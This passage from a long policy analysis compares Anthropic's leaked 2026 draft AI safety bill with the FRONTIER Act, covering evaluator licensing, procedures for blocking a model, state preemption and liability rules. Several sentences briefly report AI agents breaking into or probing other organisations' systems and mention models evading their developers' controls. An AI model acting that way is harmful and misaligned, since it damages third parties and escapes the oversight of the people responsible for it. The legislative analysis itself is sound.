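The three-year limit weakens this argument, because states could legislate again if Congress did nothing. But the federal duties would expire at the same time, and Congress would probably face pressure to renew the whole package. Three years is also a long time in AI development. Bullock's estimate depends on how many useful laws the states would have passed, which nobody can know, and on whether a Commerce Department led by a sceptic of AI safety would have used its new powers.

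Bullock would have accepted a narrower exchange in which Congress preempted only the state rules on catastrophic risk that it was replacing. OpenAI's wording is closer to that than the legislators' was, because it covers only the same frontier safety risks. But OpenAI proposed no expiry date, so its preemption could have lasted much longer than the legislators'.

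## Anthropic's draft bill beside the FRONTIER Act

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in 2026 by writing a federal bill in statutory language. The bill covers largely the same subjects as the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, so readers can compare a company's clauses with legislators' clauses.

### How the draft came to light

Politico obtained a confidential copy of Anthropic's draft bill and reported on it on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's representatives had been pitching the draft to lawmakers, though Politico did not name them or mention any plan to introduce it. A company spokesperson confirmed the draft was genuine and said it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", which the company had published in June.

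Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a longer explanation a few days later. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of it. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the June proposals written as a bill, so Anthropic drafted one and shared it with a small number of congressional offices. The draft left out some things the company wanted. Some of the company's newer ideas, such as those in chief executive Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, were not ready to be turned into law.

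The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because the FRONTIER Act had been through a public discussion draft and seven weeks of comments, while Anthropic's text had received no public scrutiny before it leaked. Representative Scott Peters, in a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the Act. The legislators' first attempt also had serious faults, and Bullock had judged it harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption.

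*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) is the most detailed criticism of the leaked text. The table below compares the provisions that Hashim and Bot Mutiny describe with the text of the FRONTIER Act published by the US House of Representatives.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | Account of the draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and can certify themselves | Bot Mutiny; Hashim | Licensed assessors for the largest developers; competent but unlicensed auditors for compliance checks |
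| Payment | Developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the results | Bot Mutiny | Same rule for compliance auditors; regulations on conflicts of interest for licensed assessors |
| Urgent warnings | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment | Bot Mutiny | Within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk |
| Who can block a model | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Bot Mutiny | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards |
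| Weight given to officials' judgment in court | None | Hashim | Considerable |
| Detailed rules from the agency | None on evaluators or on what counts as safe | Hashim | Required within 180 days |
| State powers displaced | Rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports; orders suspending a model | Bot Mutiny; Hashim | Rules on the same three subjects, but not orders suspending a model |
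| Whistleblowers | Protected | Bot Mutiny | No provision |
| Containment failures and automated AI research | Specific provisions | Hashim | Loss of control is reportable; nothing on automated research |

### Who may evaluate a developer

Both bills rely on private evaluators hired by the developer. TechCrunch, which Bot Mutiny quotes, doubted that Anthropic's system could stop payments from influencing an evaluation. The same doubt applies to the FRONTIER Act, because a very large developer would choose and pay its own assessor. A ban on paying for a favourable result helps only a little, since the developer may not rehire a strict evaluator the following year.

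The FRONTIER Act tries to counter this incentive with a licence. An organisation that wants to assess the largest developers would submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have to find that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. An assessor that was lenient to please one client would risk its whole business, because it would lose its licence if the models it verified turned out to lack acceptable protection. It would keep the licence only if it had identified the fault, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored.

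Evaluators under Anthropic's draft would have much less to lose than those under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim reports that the draft sets no standards or licensing requirements for them. Hashim quotes Bullock, who expects they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Bullock made a similar complaint about the Illinois law, but that law at least requires auditors to be competent.

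Licensing has supporters outside Congress. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, prefers it to writing detailed technical standards into law, because assessors can change their methods as the technology changes. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, makes the same argument and particularly values the government's power to revoke a licence.

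But licensing is slow. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and the largest developers would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the first assessor with spare capacity was licensed. If officials used all 180 days, assessments would begin at least a year and a half after the bill became law. Anthropic's evaluators could probably start sooner, because they would only have to register.

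The licensed assessments would also cover only the Act's top tier of developers, while those in the middle tier would need only a yearly compliance audit. Anthropic's June framework set much lower thresholds than the Act sets for its top tier. If the draft bill kept those lower thresholds, more companies would have to let outsiders evaluate their models, but no one would have vetted the evaluators' competence.

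### What evaluators can see and whom they tell

Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed assessor could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrowly tailored confidentiality rules, and the assessor's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. Commerce and the federal Attorney General could ask for the unredacted report and its supporting material. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Hashim mentions a similar right of access in Anthropic's draft, though a short account could easily omit one.

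At least every six months, the assessor would send a report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the company to negotiate the wording before officials see it. Officials would also receive reports of serious weaknesses that fell short of an emergency. In Anthropic's draft, the 72-hour duty to warn Commerce applies only to an "imminent enumerated risk".

Mowshowitz considers this flow of information crucial because an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source inside it. Officials must prove their case in court, and the company would hold much of the evidence they need.

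### What would justify blocking a model

Both bills take their minimum scale of harm from California's SB 53. Under Anthropic's draft, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The FRONTIER Act covers these as well as other weapons and some serious crimes.

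Both bills also require the risk to be imminent, but the FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk unusually broadly, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk must exist now or soon, but the harm could be months away. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge who gave "imminent" its ordinary meaning would probably want evidence that the harm was close.

TechCrunch also complained that the dangers in Anthropic's draft were "a little bit far afield" from the incidents that worried the industry in 2026, in which AI agents broke into or probed other organisations' systems. Politico noted that none of the reported incidents appeared to have caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A model could still have been blocked under either bill, because both cover the risk of harm and not only past harm. For example, an attack that hurt nobody could be evidence that the same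 model might shut down a hospital network.

Cimino defended the figures as existing California law, but said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz replied that the figures had always been a compromise, and that the attack on Hugging Face had strengthened the case for lower ones. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, so this criticism applies to the legislators too.

### Who has to go to court

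Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to sue to take a model off the market, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the developer would have to sue to return it to the market. Under either bill, the lawsuit would go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

Anthropic's draft, as Hashim describes it, would require Commerce to make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do "to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public". Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The government would surely raise that harm anyway, but the only harm the statute would expressly require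 judges to consider is the harm from the order.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use with a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The Secretary would need only a preliminary determination of imminent risk. Unless there was no time, the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem. After the order, the developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence".

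A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, require written findings and be renewable if the Secretary made new ones. The developer could ask the court to overturn an order only once it was final, and the court could do so only if the order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Anyone who broke an order would risk a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

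The June discussion draft had no such power to block a model. On this point, the legislators' text became much stricter over the summer.

### One biological finding under both bills

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on 20 March. An assessor had earlier found the model's safeguards adequate. On 1 March, new tests convince the assessor that users could get around the safeguards and that the model could guide an inexperienced biologist through most of the steps to making a dangerous pathogen, using instructions not publicly available. An attacker would still need about six months and a laboratory. The assessor considers the risk serious but doubts it is imminent.

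Under Anthropic's draft, these doubts would mean that the 72-hour duty to warn Commerce did not apply. If Commerce learned of the problem another way, such as from the developer's transparency report, it would still have to persuade a judge that the risk was imminent, even though the evaluator itself doubted this. Unless the judge granted a temporary order, the developer could release the model while the judge considered the case, and a developer that wanted to go ahead probably would.

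If the evaluator instead called the same risk imminent, Commerce would be notified within 72 hours of the completed assessment and would have about two weeks to go to court before the release. Commerce's time to act would therefore depend on whether an evaluator paid by the developer called the risk imminent.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor would have to send Commerce a supplemental report by 8 March, because its earlier finding no longer held. The report would have to discuss whether the problem threatened an imminent catastrophe. The developer would have until 15 March to describe its planned corrections, and the assessor would have until 22 March, two days after the release, to judge them. The Act does not require the developer to delay the release. Like the June draft, it contains no clear penalty for rejecting the assessor's advice, though a court could enforce a firm promise in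 the developer's framework.

But the Secretary would know about the problem before the release and could argue that it was an impending risk under the Act's broad definition. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 10 March, the release could not go ahead. The developer could request a hearing by 20 March and would get a decision by 19 April. The Secretary would have until 24 April to issue a final order, and the developer could challenge the suspension in court only after that.

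If the assessor was right, Anthropic's draft could have allowed a mass killing that the FRONTIER Act gave the government a good chance of preventing. But if the assessor was wrong, the FRONTIER Act could have kept a safe and useful model off the market for about six weeks before any judge ruled on the evidence. Allowing a mass killing is far worse because nobody can reverse it, but blocking a safe model could happen more often, and an official could do it deliberately.

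### The case against trusting the executive

Anthropic had recent reasons to fear a deliberate misuse of power. In June the Commerce Department's export controls forced it to withdraw its most advanced models. Officials decided on the controls during what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls" with the company's executives. Anthropic was also fighting in court against the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

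The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce considerable power over such a company. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, who runs the technical work, but could reject that advice. The Secretary could also pick the officer who conducts the hearing. While a provisional order lasted, courts could consider only constitutional claims. A company planning a release the following week might make a concession if the Secretary merely threatened an order.

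Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should apply a meaningful standard to guard against abuse, but he accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He cited the rules for urgent workplace and chemical dangers as a precedent for fast court action.

Mowshowitz took the danger of abuse seriously but thought Cimino had chosen the wrong comparison, because workplace accidents involve ordinary danger, whereas a mistake with a frontier model could be irreversible. Mowshowitz added that even in the workplace procedure, the government can get a temporary restraining order without telling the employer first. Mowshowitz wanted officials to be able to take a model down immediately and the company to be able to challenge the decision quickly. The government had already shown in June that it could take a model down, but it had improvised,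 and Mowshowitz believed the way it acted had damaged relations with allies and confidence in American technology.

The FRONTIER Act would protect companies from improvised orders more than its critics might expect. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials again used export controls largely for that reason, the restriction would be unenforceable. The protection is incomplete, because officials could still give another reason, such as espionage. The Secretary would also have to notify Congress within three days of issuing an order and publish any final order.

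Anthropic's draft contains a similar ban. According to Politico, it prohibits any other "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model. Cimino said the blocking procedure "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". Both descriptions could be accurate if the ban covers only suspensions for the risks listed in the bill, but Congress would need to make this clear.

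Both bills restrict improvised orders, so Anthropic's fear of such orders does not justify making the government win in court before it can block a model. Congress could address most of the remaining danger with a narrower change to the FRONTIER Act that lets the Secretary act at once but requires a judge to confirm the order within a week. This would cut the time an official with a grudge could block a model from weeks to days, without delaying orders backed by good evidence.

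### Who can strengthen the rules later

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments.

According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Since the draft would override state laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law displacing state safety rules should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Hashim finds this rigidity indefensible for a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, has said that AI might fully take over its own improvement in 2027.

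One advantage of fixed rules is that a hostile or indifferent department can't weaken them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a department that doubted the risks could set very low minimum requirements and raise the thresholds so that fewer developers were covered. But the statute's own duties would survive, and a later administration could tighten the regulations. Under Anthropic's draft, a better-informed department couldn't tighten the rules.

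### What states would lose

Both bills would stop states from making their own rules on incident reporting, outside evaluation and public disclosure of catastrophic risks, but would leave child protection to the states. Hashim expects either bill to displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date, whereas the June discussion draft limited it to three years. The Act forbids states from adopting or enforcing rules on the three subjects that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that its obligations are not "new" because they are older than the federal law. A court would have to decide whether Congress meant obligations added after the Act or any obligations that the Act itself doesn't impose.

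Because the list has only three subjects, states would keep some important powers. A state could not require outside approval before a release, but it could probably still ban unreasonably dangerous releases, as the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have done.

Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft closes this route by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A state attorney general who wanted an injunction against a dangerous model might have to rely on the Commerce Department to seek one. Calvin therefore thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model than it is under existing law. This criticism is stronger than the complaint that the draft asks too little of companies, because it means the public might be better protected if no federal law passed.

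Cimino replied that Anthropic had always wanted preemption to be narrow and tied to a very strong federal standard. He pointed out that the draft preserves states' whistleblower laws and common law on liability, and resolves ambiguities in the states' favour. But he promised to revise the preemption clause so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

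If states could set evaluator standards, those standards would partly make up for the lack of federal ones. But they might differ from state to state, which is the problem companies usually want preemption to solve. Licensing by a single federal agency, as in the FRONTIER Act, would avoid this.

### Where Anthropic's text asks for more

Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with meaningful improvements over the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, in which AI systems build stronger AI systems. The FRONTIER Act covers the first two lightly and does not mention the third. It requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft. It also requires developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, but has no specific rule on keeping a model contained.

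These subjects matter. A containment rule might have made July's attack on Hugging Face less likely. Automated research could speed up AI development so much that a safety assessment is out of date before a new model is released.

The subjects that the FRONTIER Act lists for framework regulations are only a minimum, so the Under Secretary could add containment or automated research without waiting for Congress. Anthropic's draft would put these subjects into law immediately, but its weak evaluators would make it harder to find out whether a developer was following the rules.

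Anthropic's draft would also give whistleblowers federal protection, while the FRONTIER Act has no such provision. The June discussion draft had one, but its sponsors left it out when they turned the frontier section into a separate bill. Employees could still rely on state law, or on the separate federal whistleblower bill if Congress passed it.

Hashim's overall conclusion that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act is convincing because the weaknesses affect enforcement. A company can more easily accept strict duties on security and containment if it can choose an undemanding evaluator and the government must win a difficult lawsuit before stopping a release.

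### From the June framework to the bill

The draft also differs from Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework. In the framework's first part, the company said in June that developers should test their models, use outside evaluators, disclose risks and incidents, and be accountable to the government. The second part proposed public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. Published accounts of the bill describe only duties like those in the first part.

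Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the framework, asks for a "qualified independent evaluator", but under the leaked bill, evaluators could vouch for their own qualifications. The summary also calls for "surgical" preemption that leaves states free to regulate anything outside the federal law's specific safety functions. Quartz (2026) reported the further condition that state rules should stay in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as Anthropic's proposal.

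Whether the preemption clause broke the June principle is less clear. Blocking dangerous models is one of the bill's safety functions, so overriding states' power to block them could count as surgical in a literal sense. But Cimino accepted that the wording did not match the company's intentions. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations had also told Politico that the company hoped states would keep passing stronger AI safety laws, which the federal draft would have prevented on several of the most important subjects.

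Anthropic's draft bill keeps the June proposal that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but in a weaker form. A bill has to specify who can block a model and what they have to prove, which a policy paper can leave open. Anthropic settled both questions mostly in favour of the developer.

On 7 December, Amodei gave another explanation for the differences. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and that his team had gone beyond its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document. He called the preemption language too broad and said he had not read the text. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

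This account fits Cimino's statement that policymakers had asked to see the ideas as a bill. It fits less well with the spokesperson's first response in October, which called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Amodei may be right that parts of the draft were a staff mistake, but the congressional offices that received it had no reason to doubt that it was Anthropic's position. Without the leak, they might have copied its clauses into a bill before anyone outside could object.

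### Revisions and the state of both bills

*Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic, long seen as the safety-minded laboratory, as on the defensive after the criticism. By 20 October the company had agreed to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino's firmest promise concerned preemption, while he offered only further discussion on model blocking and thresholds. No revised text appears to have been published by early December.

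Mowshowitz was not satisfied, and argued that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. Offering such weak terms as late as September suggested Anthropic would accept a compromise that Mowshowitz considered unacceptable. Hashim also objected to the timing. The FRONTIER Act predates most of the summer's incidents, and Hashim thinks a bill written after them should have been stronger.

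Some people worried that Anthropic was asking for too much. EconoTimes reported that social media users questioned whether Anthropic's strategy would disadvantage open-source competitors. The investor David Sacks had warned that safeguards for advanced systems could be a heavier burden for smaller companies and independent developers.

The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. That month, Semafor described a different bill, under negotiation by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. According to Politico, by October some safety groups were resisting that bill, as was Senator Maria Cantwell, who wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models.

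Amodei has continued to press for a federal law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported on 1 December that Amodei had again asked the government to apply his proposals to all frontier companies, and that the proposals had been coolly received outside Anthropic. Six days later, Amodei said he would personally join the company's lobbying of Congress and the states. Semafor had found in September that AI laboratories and advocacy groups were already sending Senate staff comments on the unpublished Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune text, so Anthropic does not need its own bill to influence the one senators eventually introduce.

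## Who pays for harm: liability provisions

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill are mostly about preventing catastrophes. Liability rules determine who pays if one happens anyway, or if a model causes a smaller injury. A developer that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to prevent it.

### The choices in a liability rule

Under a negligence rule, an injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm, but strict liability applies even to a careful developer.

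Negligence is hard to prove when outsiders can't see how a company built its model. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), American law dealt with a similar problem in the mid-twentieth century by adopting strict liability for defective products. For design defects, however, the rule later moved back towards negligence, and the injured person must now show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Many complaints about AI models will concern design, so even under a rule called strict liability, victims may have to prove something close to negligence.

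A rule can also put some of the burden of proof on the company. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the records of what the system did. If victims must prove everything, a company can benefit from keeping poor records.

A liability rule must also settle whether a developer is liable for other people's misuse, who may sue, and how much compliance with safety rules counts in court. Compliance might only be evidence of care, or it might give the developer a *safe harbour*, protection from liability if it meets stated conditions.

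### How a safe harbour changes the sums

Suppose a developer plans to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 billion. The developer could spend $40 million on safeguards that cut the chance to 0.4 percent, which would reduce the expected damage from $100 million to $40 million. Spending $40 million to avoid $60 million of expected damage is worthwhile for society, but the developer's own costs depend on the liability rule.

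| Liability rule | Developer's expected cost without safeguards | With safeguards | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 million | $80 million | Add them |
| Negligence, always proved | $100 million | $40 million | Add them |
| Negligence, proved one time in four | $25 million | $40 million | Skip them |
| Safe harbour for publishing a safety document | $1 million | $41 million | Skip them |
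| Safe harbour for adding the safeguards, otherwise strict liability | $100 million | $40 million | Add them |
| Strict liability, developer worth only $3 billion | $30 million | $52 million | Skip them |

Under strict liability, a developer that adds the safeguards pays for them and for the remaining expected damage. Under negligence, it pays only for the safeguards, because it has taken reasonable care. But if victims can prove negligence less than 40 percent of the time, skipping the safeguards is cheaper than adding them.

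If a safe harbour requires only a published document, costing perhaps $1 million, the developer saves $40 million by leaving out the safeguards, and the public bears the $100 million of expected damage. A safe harbour that requires the safeguards themselves preserves the incentive to add them but gives the developer no financial reason to do more. The example ignores reputation and other motives for caution.

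### Google's request

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), submitted to the consultation on the AI Action Plan, Google wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". It proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life should bear the responsibility, and any liability, for that step. Google reasoned that a developer often cannot see how a deployer uses its model, while the deployer can monitor the system and keep logs. The developer would supply documentation to help the deployer comply with the law.

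Colorado's 2026 law, an independent text, takes a related approach. In discrimination suits over automated decisions, it divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026). But a court could still hold a developer partly to blame for misuse the developer should have prevented, which Google's wording would rule out. That wording also fits poorly with Google's own principle, because the developer controls the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

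Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes yearly audits and an industry-funded regulator under federal oversight, but contains no liability rule for frontier models. Auditors would send their final reports to the regulator confidentially, so an injured person might need a court order to see them.

### Illinois SB 3444

OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that gave developers much broader protection. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. Under it, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided it met some conditions on publication. Critical harms started at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. New York's legislature had used nearly the same definition in the RAISE Act for harms it wanted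 developers to prevent.

The liability protection would have applied only once the harm became catastrophic. A developer whose carelessness injured 99 people could have had to compensate all of them, but it might have owed nothing if it had injured 100.

The developer had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol until it released the model. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and security, with examples of actions the developer "may take" if a model crossed a danger threshold. These conditions did not apply if the developer did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice or letting a federal agency test its models. It would then count as compliant without having to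 show that it had followed its protocol, and the bill set no penalties.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that the law usually ignores a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous. Lior expected intent to be very hard to prove. Recklessness would be easier to prove against a developer that had measured a serious risk and ignored it. For example, a developer that had put a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in writing could lose its protection, so the bill would have given developers a reason not to estimate such risks too carefully.

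Anthropic appears to have been the only AI company that publicly opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which, according to Munis, would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that SB 3444's sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI", which suggests but does not prove that OpenAI helped to write it. In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the safe harbour. Niedermeyer said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had said nothing about liability. This explanation is hard to accept, because the bill made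 publishing a protocol a condition of the safe harbour and did not otherwise require it. Without the safe harbour, the transparency provisions had no force.

The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the bill's official record (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). By then OpenAI had joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, the successor to SB 3261. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). The bill's liability for harm to children probably did not survive. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) does not list liability among the law's most notable additions to the California model.

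### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, took the opposite approach in the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress. It treats AI systems of any size as products. A person harmed by one could sue its developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or a dangerous defect. Liability for a dangerous defect would be strict, so the developer would have to pay even if it had "exercised all possible care".

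The bill directly conflicts with Google's request on misuse. A developer would be liable for a defect that made its product unreasonably dangerous when people "used or misused" it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It would not be liable for harm caused solely by a deployer's substantial, unanticipated changes to the product.

Under the AI LEAD Act, individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue, and companies could not use contracts to take those rights away. SB 53's penalties, by contrast, do not compensate victims. Complying with a safety regulation would count in a developer's favour under the AI LEAD Act, but the developer could still lose. States could also pass stronger protections.

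The bill's strict liability rule never defines a "defective condition". For careless design, the bill usually requires proof of a reasonable alternative design. If courts applied the same test to strict liability claims, they would repeat the drift towards negligence that *Law Proofing the Future* describes. Few victims could afford to show how a developer should have trained a frontier model differently.

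Companies have a fairer objection to the bill's treatment of past conduct. The bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier, and developers cannot change how careful they were before then.

Consumer and children's groups supported the bill. In a statement carried by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Transparency Coalition argued that product liability already covers everything from car brakes to aspirin and should cover AI too.

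### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

At least one academic proposal would limit developers' liability. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a system modelled on nuclear power. The developer of a frontier model would be strictly liable for catastrophes, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable to the victims. In return, the law would cap the developer's liability, though at a level well above what the developer could pay from its own assets. The law would also require insurance. Capping liability and placing it on one party would make the risk easier to insure.

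Some independent authors also favour liability protection for careful companies. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes "reduced liability for responsible developers" as part of a package that includes oversight by regulators. The main difference is that SB 3444 requires little of companies in return.

### Whether developers can foresee misuse

Google's argument is strongest for uses that a developer does not see or control, such as when a business runs its own copy of a model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) accepts that negligence may be hard to prove when an AI agent behaves unpredictably. A developer could also argue that a user who deliberately defeated its safeguards broke the chain of causation. But the developer would then have to identify the user, prove that the user deliberately defeated the safeguards, and perhaps show that they were adequate.

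A developer can often foresee a kind of misuse without knowing who will attempt it. Companies list the misuse they expect in their voluntary safety frameworks, and Google's 2026 paper proposes testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons. A company that tests for a danger would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

Some ordinary errors are foreseeable too. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that fabricated legal material can be a calculable result of a model's design and input. But it places immediate responsibility on the lawyer who files the document, which supports Google's point about control. The AI LEAD Act's reasonable foreseeability test handles these cases better than a blanket exemption, because a court can excuse the developer when the misuse was bizarre.

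### Whether liability can replace detailed rules

Liability lets a developer choose its own precautions, which is useful when officials know less than the company does. In 2024, Anthropic made a similar argument for deterrence over prescriptive rules. A company that relies on this argument contradicts itself if it asks for a safe harbour as weak as SB 3444's, which would remove most of the deterrence.

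Negligence law gives companies less freedom to choose their precautions than it seems to, because judges and juries decide which precautions were reasonable. In English law, however, professionals are not negligent under *Bolam* if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts. If courts applied that rule to AI, companies could partly set their own legal standard through their safety frameworks.

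Deterrence also requires executives to take the risk seriously. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) describes an industry in which developers race for market share and founders tend to be overconfident. Safety research also benefits competitors that did not pay for it. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. A founder who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero will see no benefit in the safeguards in the worked example, even under strict liability.

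### Whether anyone could pay

A company is *judgment-proof* if it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it causes. The $3 billion developer in the example skips the safeguards because it cannot lose more than it has. Insurance for the full $10 billion could restore the incentive to include them, but only if the insurer charged less for a safer model. With a flat premium, the developer would still save money by leaving them out.

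Trout estimates that commercial insurance can cover one company for at most about $20 billion. Using figures from mid-2025, he judges that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much, but that many start-ups would go bankrupt. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion, but by May 2026, Transformer reported, it was about to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. Although a valuation is not cash and would fall after a disaster, some AI companies could now clearly pay for losses of $20 billion. No AI company or insurer could cover a catastrophe costing trillions.

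A company's inability to pay full damages is a poor reason to excuse it from paying any. Under the AI LEAD Act, a victim could recover from the deployer if the developer were insolvent. This would help victims but could be harsh on a small business that had used a model as intended.

Trout would require the leading developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks from a specialised insurer, ideally one they owned jointly. He would not let a developer rely solely on an insurer it alone owned, since that would leave the risk with the same company. An outside insurer could inspect developers, price their risks and refuse cover to careless ones. But insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the idea, though he says the company did not fund the research.

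### Why frontier laws leave liability out

Independent drafts often omit rules on who pays for harm. Gizmodo notes that the California safety law OpenAI backed created no liability rules. Politics probably played a part, since Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included them.

Legislators also had less need to act on liability than on disclosure, because ordinary injury law already applies to AI companies. Families have sued OpenAI under that law for wrongful death after relatives who had talked to ChatGPT killed themselves. Disclosure laws may help such claims, since a safety framework that a company published and then ignored could be evidence of negligence.

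A law that does not mention liability therefore leaves victims much better off than SB 3444 would have, unless it is a federal law that displaces state injury claims. The June congressional draft preserved those claims, and Anthropic says its own bill does too.

Some officials want more than existing law provides. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, Florida's attorney general has accused OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University. The attorney general now wants a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes.

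## Bills before and after companies asked for changes

SB 1047, a California bill with liability rules, went through several published versions in 2024. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill but would support it if legislators made all the amendments it proposed. The committee amended the bill in mid-August, the legislature passed it two weeks later, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September.

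### SB 1047 from introduction to veto

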